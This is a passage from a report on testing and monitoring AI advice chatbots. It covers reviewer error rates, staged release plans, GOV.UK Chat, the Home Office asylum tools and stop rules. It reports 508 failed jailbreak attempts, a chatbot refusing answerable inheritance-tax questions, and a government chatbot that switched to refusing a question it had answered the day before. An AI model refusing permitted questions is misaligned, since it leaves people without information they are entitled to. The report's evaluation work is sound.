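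Rates of use are even harder to interpret. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* found that over 45% of AI-written letters were ready to send unchanged and a further 47% needed only minor edits. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), health workers in New York used only 19.4% of drafts. However, the software wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that staff never replied to, so the low rate does not mean that the unused drafts were bad.

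Citizens Advice has kept its supervisors despite the 80% figure. In *Building Caddy*, published by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations in March 2025, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the supervisor "a crucial safeguard". He said the charity planned to automate responses that are consistently correct. According to Stanford Law School, the aim is a bank of vetted answers that Caddy could use without review, perhaps eventually in a chatbot for clients with basic questions.

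A bank of vetted answers is safer than sending out new drafts unchecked, because an expert has read every answer. However, the system could give a lodger the vetted answer for private tenants, or keep using an answer after the law changes. When clients ask the questions themselves, they may also leave out facts that a trained adviser would know to mention, such as that the landlady lives in the house.

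### How often reviewers miss errors

One group of doctors did about as badly as the bottom row of the approval table. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, a miss rate of 65% to 75%. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Four planted errors are too few to give a general rate, and doctors may take more care with real patients.

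A larger experiment tested people whose work is closer to the charity's. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. One group worked alone and got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%.

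Good suggestions helped caseworkers a great deal, and those with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate got 76% of the questions right. On questions where the chatbot could be wrong, caseworkers' accuracy was 38% without a suggestion and 18 points lower with a wrong one. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, although that comparison covers only four questions. Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, and the correlation between a chatbot's real accuracy and their estimate of it was only 0.04.

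These results also support an argument against human review, since a reviewer who knows less than the system can make its answers worse. Caseworkers with a perfect or nearly perfect chatbot were about 20 points less accurate than the chatbot itself, because they rejected many correct suggestions.

That argument applies less well to a supervisor who can look up the rule. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use outside tools and deliberately chose difficult questions, about half of which the caseworkers considered typical of their daily work. For the same reasons, 49% is not an estimate of h for a real service. Still, the result suggests that an organisation should measure h rather than assume it is 90%.

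Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. People who review the answers of a chatbot that is usually right may come to trust it in a similar way.

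Even people who already know the answer can be swayed by a chatbot. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India answered straightforward questions, such as when a child should be vaccinated. They followed 84.7% of the chatbot's correct advice and 58.7% of its incorrect advice.

Some reviewers do much better. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received, and all but the least experienced of the six physicians removed them. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that reviewers may find omissions particularly hard to spot, and the missing exception for lodgers is an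 error of this kind.

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by mixing drafts with known errors among the real ones and stopping the planted drafts before they reach a client. Doing this regularly might also keep reviewers alert. In a survey of clinicians, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, respondents checked more of the drafted text if they had seen AI errors and less if they trusted the tools more, although the survey cannot show which caused which.

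Over-trust also affects the handover. If the charity's system attaches a draft answer to a question it passes on, a busy adviser may accept the draft without checking it. The adviser should therefore read the tenant's own words and form a view before seeing the draft.

### The right to reach a person

Human staff are of little use to customers who cannot reach them. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, uses the phrase "chatbot purgatory" for an endless loop of automated replies. The committee considers such loops especially harmful for people with urgent or sensitive problems, such as a disputed debt.

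California has since passed a law on this, AB 1609, signed on 28 September 2026. It applies to businesses with annual revenue above $500 million and should take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), customers must be able to ask for a person during business hours through ordinary commands or menu choices. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits to 15 minutes each and total waiting to an hour.

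A first violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. Only public prosecutors can bring a case under this law, so customers cannot sue. Most hospital communications are exempt, and the 15-minute limit does not apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail.

The law regulates access and waiting times, but does not require the business to pass on the conversation or give the agent authority to solve the problem. A company could connect every customer to an agent within ten minutes and still have a very low h.

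An earlier version of the bill set the limit at five minutes. The Reason Foundation, a US think tank that favours free markets, objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that this was too rigid. The objection has some force, because with three advisers about half of the charity's tenants would wait more than five minutes, compared with 29% who would wait more than 15.

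The congress.wiki page *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* describes a U.S. Senate bill that would require companies to disclose when customer service uses AI and to transfer customers immediately to a person in the United States if they ask. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline still listed it as a proposal in May 2026. Another California law, SB 243, has required safety measures for "companion chatbots", including protocols for self-harm, since January 2026. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) notes that the law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so a company with an exempt chatbot has to decide for itself when signs of distress should trigger a transfer to a person.

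## Verifying the conditions in pilots and live use

A held-out test shows how the charity's system answers questions that tenants asked last year. The charity has to run the system on live questions to find out how well it answers this year's. It can do that in stages, so that advisers keep catching mistakes until the results justify reading fewer answers.

### Five stages of release

Before the first stage, the charity writes down which result moves the system forward and which moves it back.

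| Stage | Who reads the answers | Result that permits the next stage | Result that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Advisers only | The held-out test meets every required level | Any missed level: developers repair the system and test it on new questions |
| Silent running | Advisers, after sending the tenant their own reply | No serious errors in 1,200 high-risk drafts (about six weeks) | A serious error: repair, then a new offline test |
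| Approval of every answer | An adviser, then the tenant | No serious errors in 16,000 drafts (about two months) | A serious error: repair, then a new offline test |
| Review after delivery | The tenant, then an adviser within one working day | A month with no more than two serious errors | Five or more serious errors in a month: back to approval |
| Sampled checks | The tenant, and an adviser for some answers | None, because the checks continue | Any result that triggers a stop rule |

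In silent running, the system drafts an answer to every incoming question, while advisers reply as usual without seeing the draft. A second adviser then compares the draft with the reply. This tests the system on current questions in their real proportions, and the draft cannot influence the first adviser's reply. But tenants see only the adviser's reply, so this stage reveals little about the follow-up questions that the system's answers would prompt.

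The approval stage provides evidence that the offline test could not, because reading a draft takes much less time than writing a reference answer. The trustees' limit of 0.025% requires 12,000 perfectly checked drafts with no serious errors. If planted errors show that advisers catch three bad drafts in four, they must instead check 16,000 drafts without detecting a serious error, which takes 800 hours. As in the offline test, a system that made serious errors at half the permitted rate would probably still fail.

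Reviewing answers after delivery saves no adviser time, because someone still reads all 8,000 a month. Tenants get their answers at once, even at night, and the charity can see how they respond. But a serious error reaches the tenant before an adviser sees it, so this stage suits only questions where a phone call the next morning can correct a wrong answer. Questions about violence or an imminent court hearing should stay with advisers. Different topics can be at different stages, and some may never leave the approval stage, where Citizens Advice has kept Caddy.

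Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, an essay by an advisory firm, explains why a successful pilot can be misleading. Pilots have narrow tasks, selected documents and specialists paying close attention. If the results depended on expert review, an organisation that then removes the experts is running a different service from the one it tested.

### What Utah's first 500 patients could prove

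A medical pilot in Utah loosens its checks in a similar order. Since October 2026, the state has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews each decision afterwards, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

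By the rule of three, 100 cases without an error would rule out error rates above about 3%, and 500 would rule out rates above about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error. If physicians missed three in ten, the limits would rise to about 4.2% and 0.85%.

Five hundred patients may also include nobody with an unusual problem. If a problem affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 will have it. The short list of treatments therefore matters as much as the number of patients, because it limits the harm from a mistake that nobody has seen yet.

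The housing charity could not use these numbers, because a serious-error rate of 0.6% would mean 48 serious errors in 8,000 answers, 24 times the trustees' limit. Any organisation that uses this design also needs an error limit for each stage, because reaching the 100th patient shows only that 100 people have used the service.

### How GOV.UK Chat reached the public

The Government Digital Service (GDS) released GOV.UK Chat without having staff approve each answer. It limited how many people could use the chatbot and widened access in steps.

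Its developers built the first prototype in July 2023. Nearly 70% of early users called it useful, but the tests exposed problems with accuracy and safety. The Government Digital Service then set six criteria for judging each new version:

- groundedness
- relevance and answer rate, including correct handling of questions outside its scope
- factual accuracy
- factual completeness
- reliability, meaning consistent performance and answers
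- reputational safety, meaning a low risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

Each new version was meant to improve at least one criterion without harming the others. Developers used LLM judges for frequent tests, experts to read conversations, and automatic monitoring to flag live answers for human review.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, which GDS attributes to its data scientists' work and to better underlying models.

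For the 90% accuracy figure, assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed were correct on part of the question. GDS taught the chatbot to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. It reports that the chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope.

Users made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, meaning to trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and all of them failed. If those attempts were a random sample of future ones, they would rule out a success rate above about 0.6%. But determined attackers learn from failure, so later attempts may be harder to stop. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the system, says nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

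The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the chatbot available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. GDS said at launch that performance matched the recent pilot, but gave no figures. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, still calls the tool experimental and gives no newer accuracy score.

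### GOV.UK Chat against the four conditions

| Condition | Published evidence | What the figures leave out | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested answer quality | 90% accuracy, based on expert and automated grading | Results by topic and severity, the sample behind the 90%, and the required level | Partly met |
| A source for every claim | Links to GOV.UK pages with each answer | The share of claims that those pages support | Not shown |
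| Refusal when the evidence is thin | An 88% answer rate for in-scope questions, with clarifying questions and partial answers | How often it refuses unanswerable questions, and how often it refuses answerable ones | Not shown |
| A working route to a person | Helplines remain open | Any handover from the chatbot | Not met |

Suppose the 90% applies to the answers that users receive. Of 100 in-scope questions, 88 then get an answer and 12 get none. About 79 of the 88 answers are fully accurate, and the other nine are not. If all 15,000 questions in the first seven weeks were in scope, about 1,300 answers were not fully accurate, or 27 a day.

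Many of those 27 were probably harmless, but the published figures don't show how many. GDS reports one average for all topics, and live demand has been strongest for tax, driving and benefits, where an omission can cost money. Sampling error is a smaller worry. GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot, and if the 90% figure came from those, its margin of error would be about 1.6 points either way.

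The figures for user opinion are weaker. GDS reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study analysed 45 survey responses, and these percentages are consistent with 33 and 29 of them. If the percentages come from those responses, the true share of users who found the chatbot useful could be between about 58% and 85%.

Accuracy may also depend on the length of the conversation. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that clearing their earlier messages before starting a new topic will make the answers more accurate. A test that put every question into a fresh chat would miss any errors that earlier messages cause.

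The terms of use in the Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) describe a list of linked pages beneath each of the chatbot's answers, but Which? describes a link for each point. GDS measures groundedness but has not published the result. The terms also make users responsible for checking accuracy, although most chatbot users in the studies of citations rarely opened a source.

Some pilot users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. GDS said in March 2026 that it did not support this and was working on a handover within the same chat for the longer term. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, says helplines will stay open, but callers have to explain their problem again.

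The case for launching anyway is that GOV.UK Chat adds to the existing website and helplines without replacing them. According to the official record, users found answers faster with it than by browsing, and about as quickly as with GOV.UK's own search. This argument is reasonable for questions about passport fees but weaker for those about a benefit claim or a tax bill, where someone may act on a confidently worded but incomplete answer without looking further.

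Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", according to Public Sector Network. The only comparison GDS has published is with consumer AI assistants, which it says score lower on government questions. To support Murray's claim, GDS would have to put the same questions to helpline staff.

### What outside testers found

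The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on behalf of people who cannot afford tax advice, asked the chatbot common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes one answer as comprehensive. The answer correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest does not by itself require a tax return, and mentioned other reasons someone might need to file one.

In another answer, the chatbot wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would not give rise to capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax even though they received no money.

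A third answer began with a flat "No" when a user with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they would have to give back their winter fuel payment. The charge applies to people whose total taxable income is above £35,000, so someone with other income might owe it. The chatbot mentioned the threshold further down, where a pensioner who stopped after the first line would miss it.

LITRG judged the chatbot to be less than 90% accurate on tax, but gave no figure and acknowledged that its sample was small. The test cannot establish an error rate, but it does show errors that could cost people money on tax, the most popular subject. That is a good reason for GDS to publish a separate score for tax. LITRG's July follow-up, *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (Tax Adviser, 2026), reports the same answers and notes that the chatbot does not draw on the tax authority's detailed internal manuals.

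Other testers found similar omissions. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) says The Times reported that the tax expert Dan Neidle had found misleading answers about childcare and capital gains tax. Public Sector Network describes an exchange in which a user earning £99,000 asked how a £1,000 rise would affect tax-free childcare. The chatbot reportedly replied that no upper income limit affected them at that level. Eligibility ends when expected adjusted net income exceeds £100,000, so a few pounds of savings interest could make that answer wrong.

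Which? also found what looks like over-refusal. Its writer asked several times how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate and got no answer, even after rewording the question. GDS blocks the chatbot from giving financial advice, so the refusal may have followed the rules. But a system can list the published exemptions without recommending a plan.

### The Home Office's asylum policy search

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, has a chatbot for its caseworkers called Asylum Policy Search. It finds and summarises official notes about conditions in the countries that people have fled. The caseworkers are trained and can open the full note, so a wrong answer may do no harm. But the asylum seeker never sees the answer and so cannot point out a mistake, as a user of GOV.UK Chat might.

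The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot from October to December 2024 in which 50 caseworkers used the tool and 30 worked without it. Users saved an average of 37 minutes a case. They reported that 82% of queries returned enough information and references. Of the 39 who answered a survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the notes accurately. Sampled decisions were of similar quality in both groups.

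None of these figures is an error rate. A caseworker who has not read the full note cannot tell whether the summary left something out, so confidence is weak evidence of accuracy. The department measured accuracy for its other tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, which condenses interview transcripts. Specialists read every summary before its use in the pilot and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, the minister's written reply gave the 9% figure for summaries but no figure for policy search (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

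The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring in any wider release and a full evaluation afterwards. All asylum decision-makers have had access to policy search since July 2025. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that the Home Office had no quality control for the text the tool generates and no plans for an independent audit of either tool. Open Rights Group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it based the findings on ministers' answers, letters and freedom-of-information responses.

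The same investigation criticises the department for having experts check only 0.3% of the case summaries generated between April and July. That share matters less than the number checked, which mainly determines how precise the estimated failure rate is. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked failed, or 22%. If the department chose them at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. A result like this should return a tool to an earlier stage. A similar sample would give policy search its first error rate.

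The two sides also disagree about how much protection the caseworkers provide. The department's evaluation says that caseworkers cannot decide a claim from policy search alone and need to open the full note. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* says that nobody requires them to check the tool's output against the source, and that the only oversight is a feedback inbox, which the department set up after the tool was in use. The Home Office could settle part of this by recording how often caseworkers open the note.

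In October 2026 a spokesperson repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and said the department regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) adds that the borders inspector is considering an investigation. A year earlier, the inspector had found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied".

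### Monitoring a live system

In the last stage, the charity's advisers still read all 800 answers a month on high-risk questions, which takes 40 hours. They also read a random sample of 400 other answers, which takes another 20 hours. Review then takes 60 hours a month instead of 400.

The random sample is good at detecting common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If errors of all kinds doubled from 2.5% to 5%, the advisers would expect to find 20 in 400 answers instead of 10. But if 8,000 answers contained two serious errors, a random sample of 400 would have only about a 10% chance of including either. The advisers therefore read every high-risk answer.

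Complaints reveal errors that sampling misses, if tenants can find the complaint button. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat users have to open a menu beside the text box to give feedback. The charity could put "Is this wrong?" under every answer and have an adviser reply within a day. It should use the complaints to find errors, not to estimate how common they are.

After finding an error, staff also need to find other tenants who may have received the same answer. If the system logs which documents it used for each answer, staff can list every answer that relied on the section 21 leaflet. If the leaflet misled 40 tenants a month for three months, the charity would have 120 people to contact, and could reach only those who left a phone number or email address.

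GOV.UK Chat keeps questions and answers for 12 months, separately from users' login identities. This protects privacy but makes it harder to contact someone who received a wrong answer. GDS could still place a correction in the saved conversation, which users can see for 90 days.

The document collection needs monitoring too. Whenever an editor publishes or changes a page on GOV.UK, the publishing system sends the new text to the chatbot's search index. This keeps the answers current, but last month's test may have used different pages. The charity's reference answers list their source pages, so the charity can rerun the related questions whenever a page changes.

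### Why test results expire

America.gov, a US government chatbot, changed an answer within a day of its launch on 29 September 2026. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a service that draws on more than 29,000 official sources, with Google as its technology partner. When asked on the first day about widespread voter fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot said that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. When asked the same question on 30 September, it said that it did not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections.

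*US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, says it was unclear whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated. The difference in answers could also be ordinary variation between attempts. On the same day, the chatbot still contradicted the president's claim about record inflation.

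Whatever the cause, a test from 29 September no longer described the service on 30 September. An accuracy score might not have revealed the change, because a refusal contains no false statement. The charity therefore tracks refusals as well as errors, and puts 50 fixed questions to its system every night. These can expose a sudden change, although 50 questions are too few to measure a low error rate. If an answer changes in substance, an adviser looks at it the next morning.

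When the charity itself changes the model or the instructions, it should compare the old and new versions question by question, because two versions with the same number of errors can fail on different questions. If each gets 20 of the same 500 questions wrong, 12 of the new version's errors may be on questions that the old one answered correctly. If one of those 12 wrong answers is that a lodger cannot be evicted, the charity should not release the new version.

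A larger change sends the system back to an earlier stage. If only the wording of the greeting changes, the charity just runs the nightly questions. A new model affects retrieval thresholds, refusals and writing style, so the charity repeats the held-out test with fresh questions, runs the new version silently and returns to the approval stage. A new function needs its own tests from the start. For example, America.gov plans to support applications and renewals from 2027, but good answers about a form do not show that a system can submit one correctly.

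The charity should choose a fixed, dated version of the model where the supplier offers one, as GDS did in its 2025 pilot, to avoid unannounced changes. It should also find out when the supplier will withdraw that version, or it may have to retest in a hurry.

### When to stop

A stop rule states in advance which results require switching off all or part of the system, and who has the authority to switch it off. The charity gives that authority to the head of its advice team, because developers may be reluctant to stop their own project.

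A single reply that sends a tenant back to a violent partner, or a single fault that shows one person's messages to another, is enough to stop the service the same day.

For other serious errors, the charity has to allow for chance. The trustees tolerate an average of two a month. If the true average were exactly two, three or more would occur in about a third of all months, so stopping the service at three would often be unnecessary. Five or more would occur in only about 5% of months. If the average rose to eight, five or more would occur in 90% of months. Five is therefore a reasonable trigger, although it will usually miss a rise from two to three.

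If the charity switched off the whole system, advisers would receive 8,000 more questions a month, or 1,600 hours of work at 12 minutes each. A charity that cannot handle that workload will be tempted to ignore its own rule for stopping, much as New York City kept its chatbot running. Switching off only the eviction topic is more realistic, since it would add 800 questions and 160 hours a month. The charity should rehearse the switch-off before launch, including the message that tenants will see.

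### Who should do the checking

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They know how the system works, can run hundreds of questions every night and can fix a fault within hours. But they also want to launch, and they choose what counts as an error. In New York and at Canada's tax agency, outside auditors found much lower accuracy than the organisations had reported.

A separate team within the organisation can read private conversations without sending them to anyone else, and can keep the held-out questions away from the developers. But it may report to the developers' director, who has promised a launch date.

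Governments often use a version of this arrangement. The Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce agreed the methods for the Home Office pilots, which is useful, but users' confidence is still not a measure of accuracy. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GOV.UK Chat's defences against misuse. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Lloyd (2026) says that "independent evaluation" also assesses the chatbot's effectiveness, but she names no evaluator and gives no results. She names Anthropic, which supplies the model, as a partner in the safety testing.

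Full Fact argues that outsiders should do the checking. It cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that there is now broad agreement on independent auditors who have access to companies' systems but are not embedded in the companies. Full Fact has an interest in this argument because it runs an outside benchmark itself, but outsiders have less reason to excuse a bad result. They may also know the subject better. LITRG needed only a short list of tax questions to find an error that a national average had hidden.

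Outsiders without access can find errors but cannot measure how often they occur. LITRG could not draw a random sample of real conversations or see which version had answered. Access can be hard to get. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, the UK's information regulator, allowed the Home Office to withhold requested information about the evaluation of its pilots.

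The charity can divide the work by these strengths. Developers run the nightly questions, while the advice team keeps the held-out set, grades the samples and controls the off switch. Once a year, after staff have removed names and addresses from the logs, an outside housing specialist picks 400 answers at random, grades them and publishes the results. At three minutes an answer, the grading takes about 20 hours, so two small charities could do it for each other.
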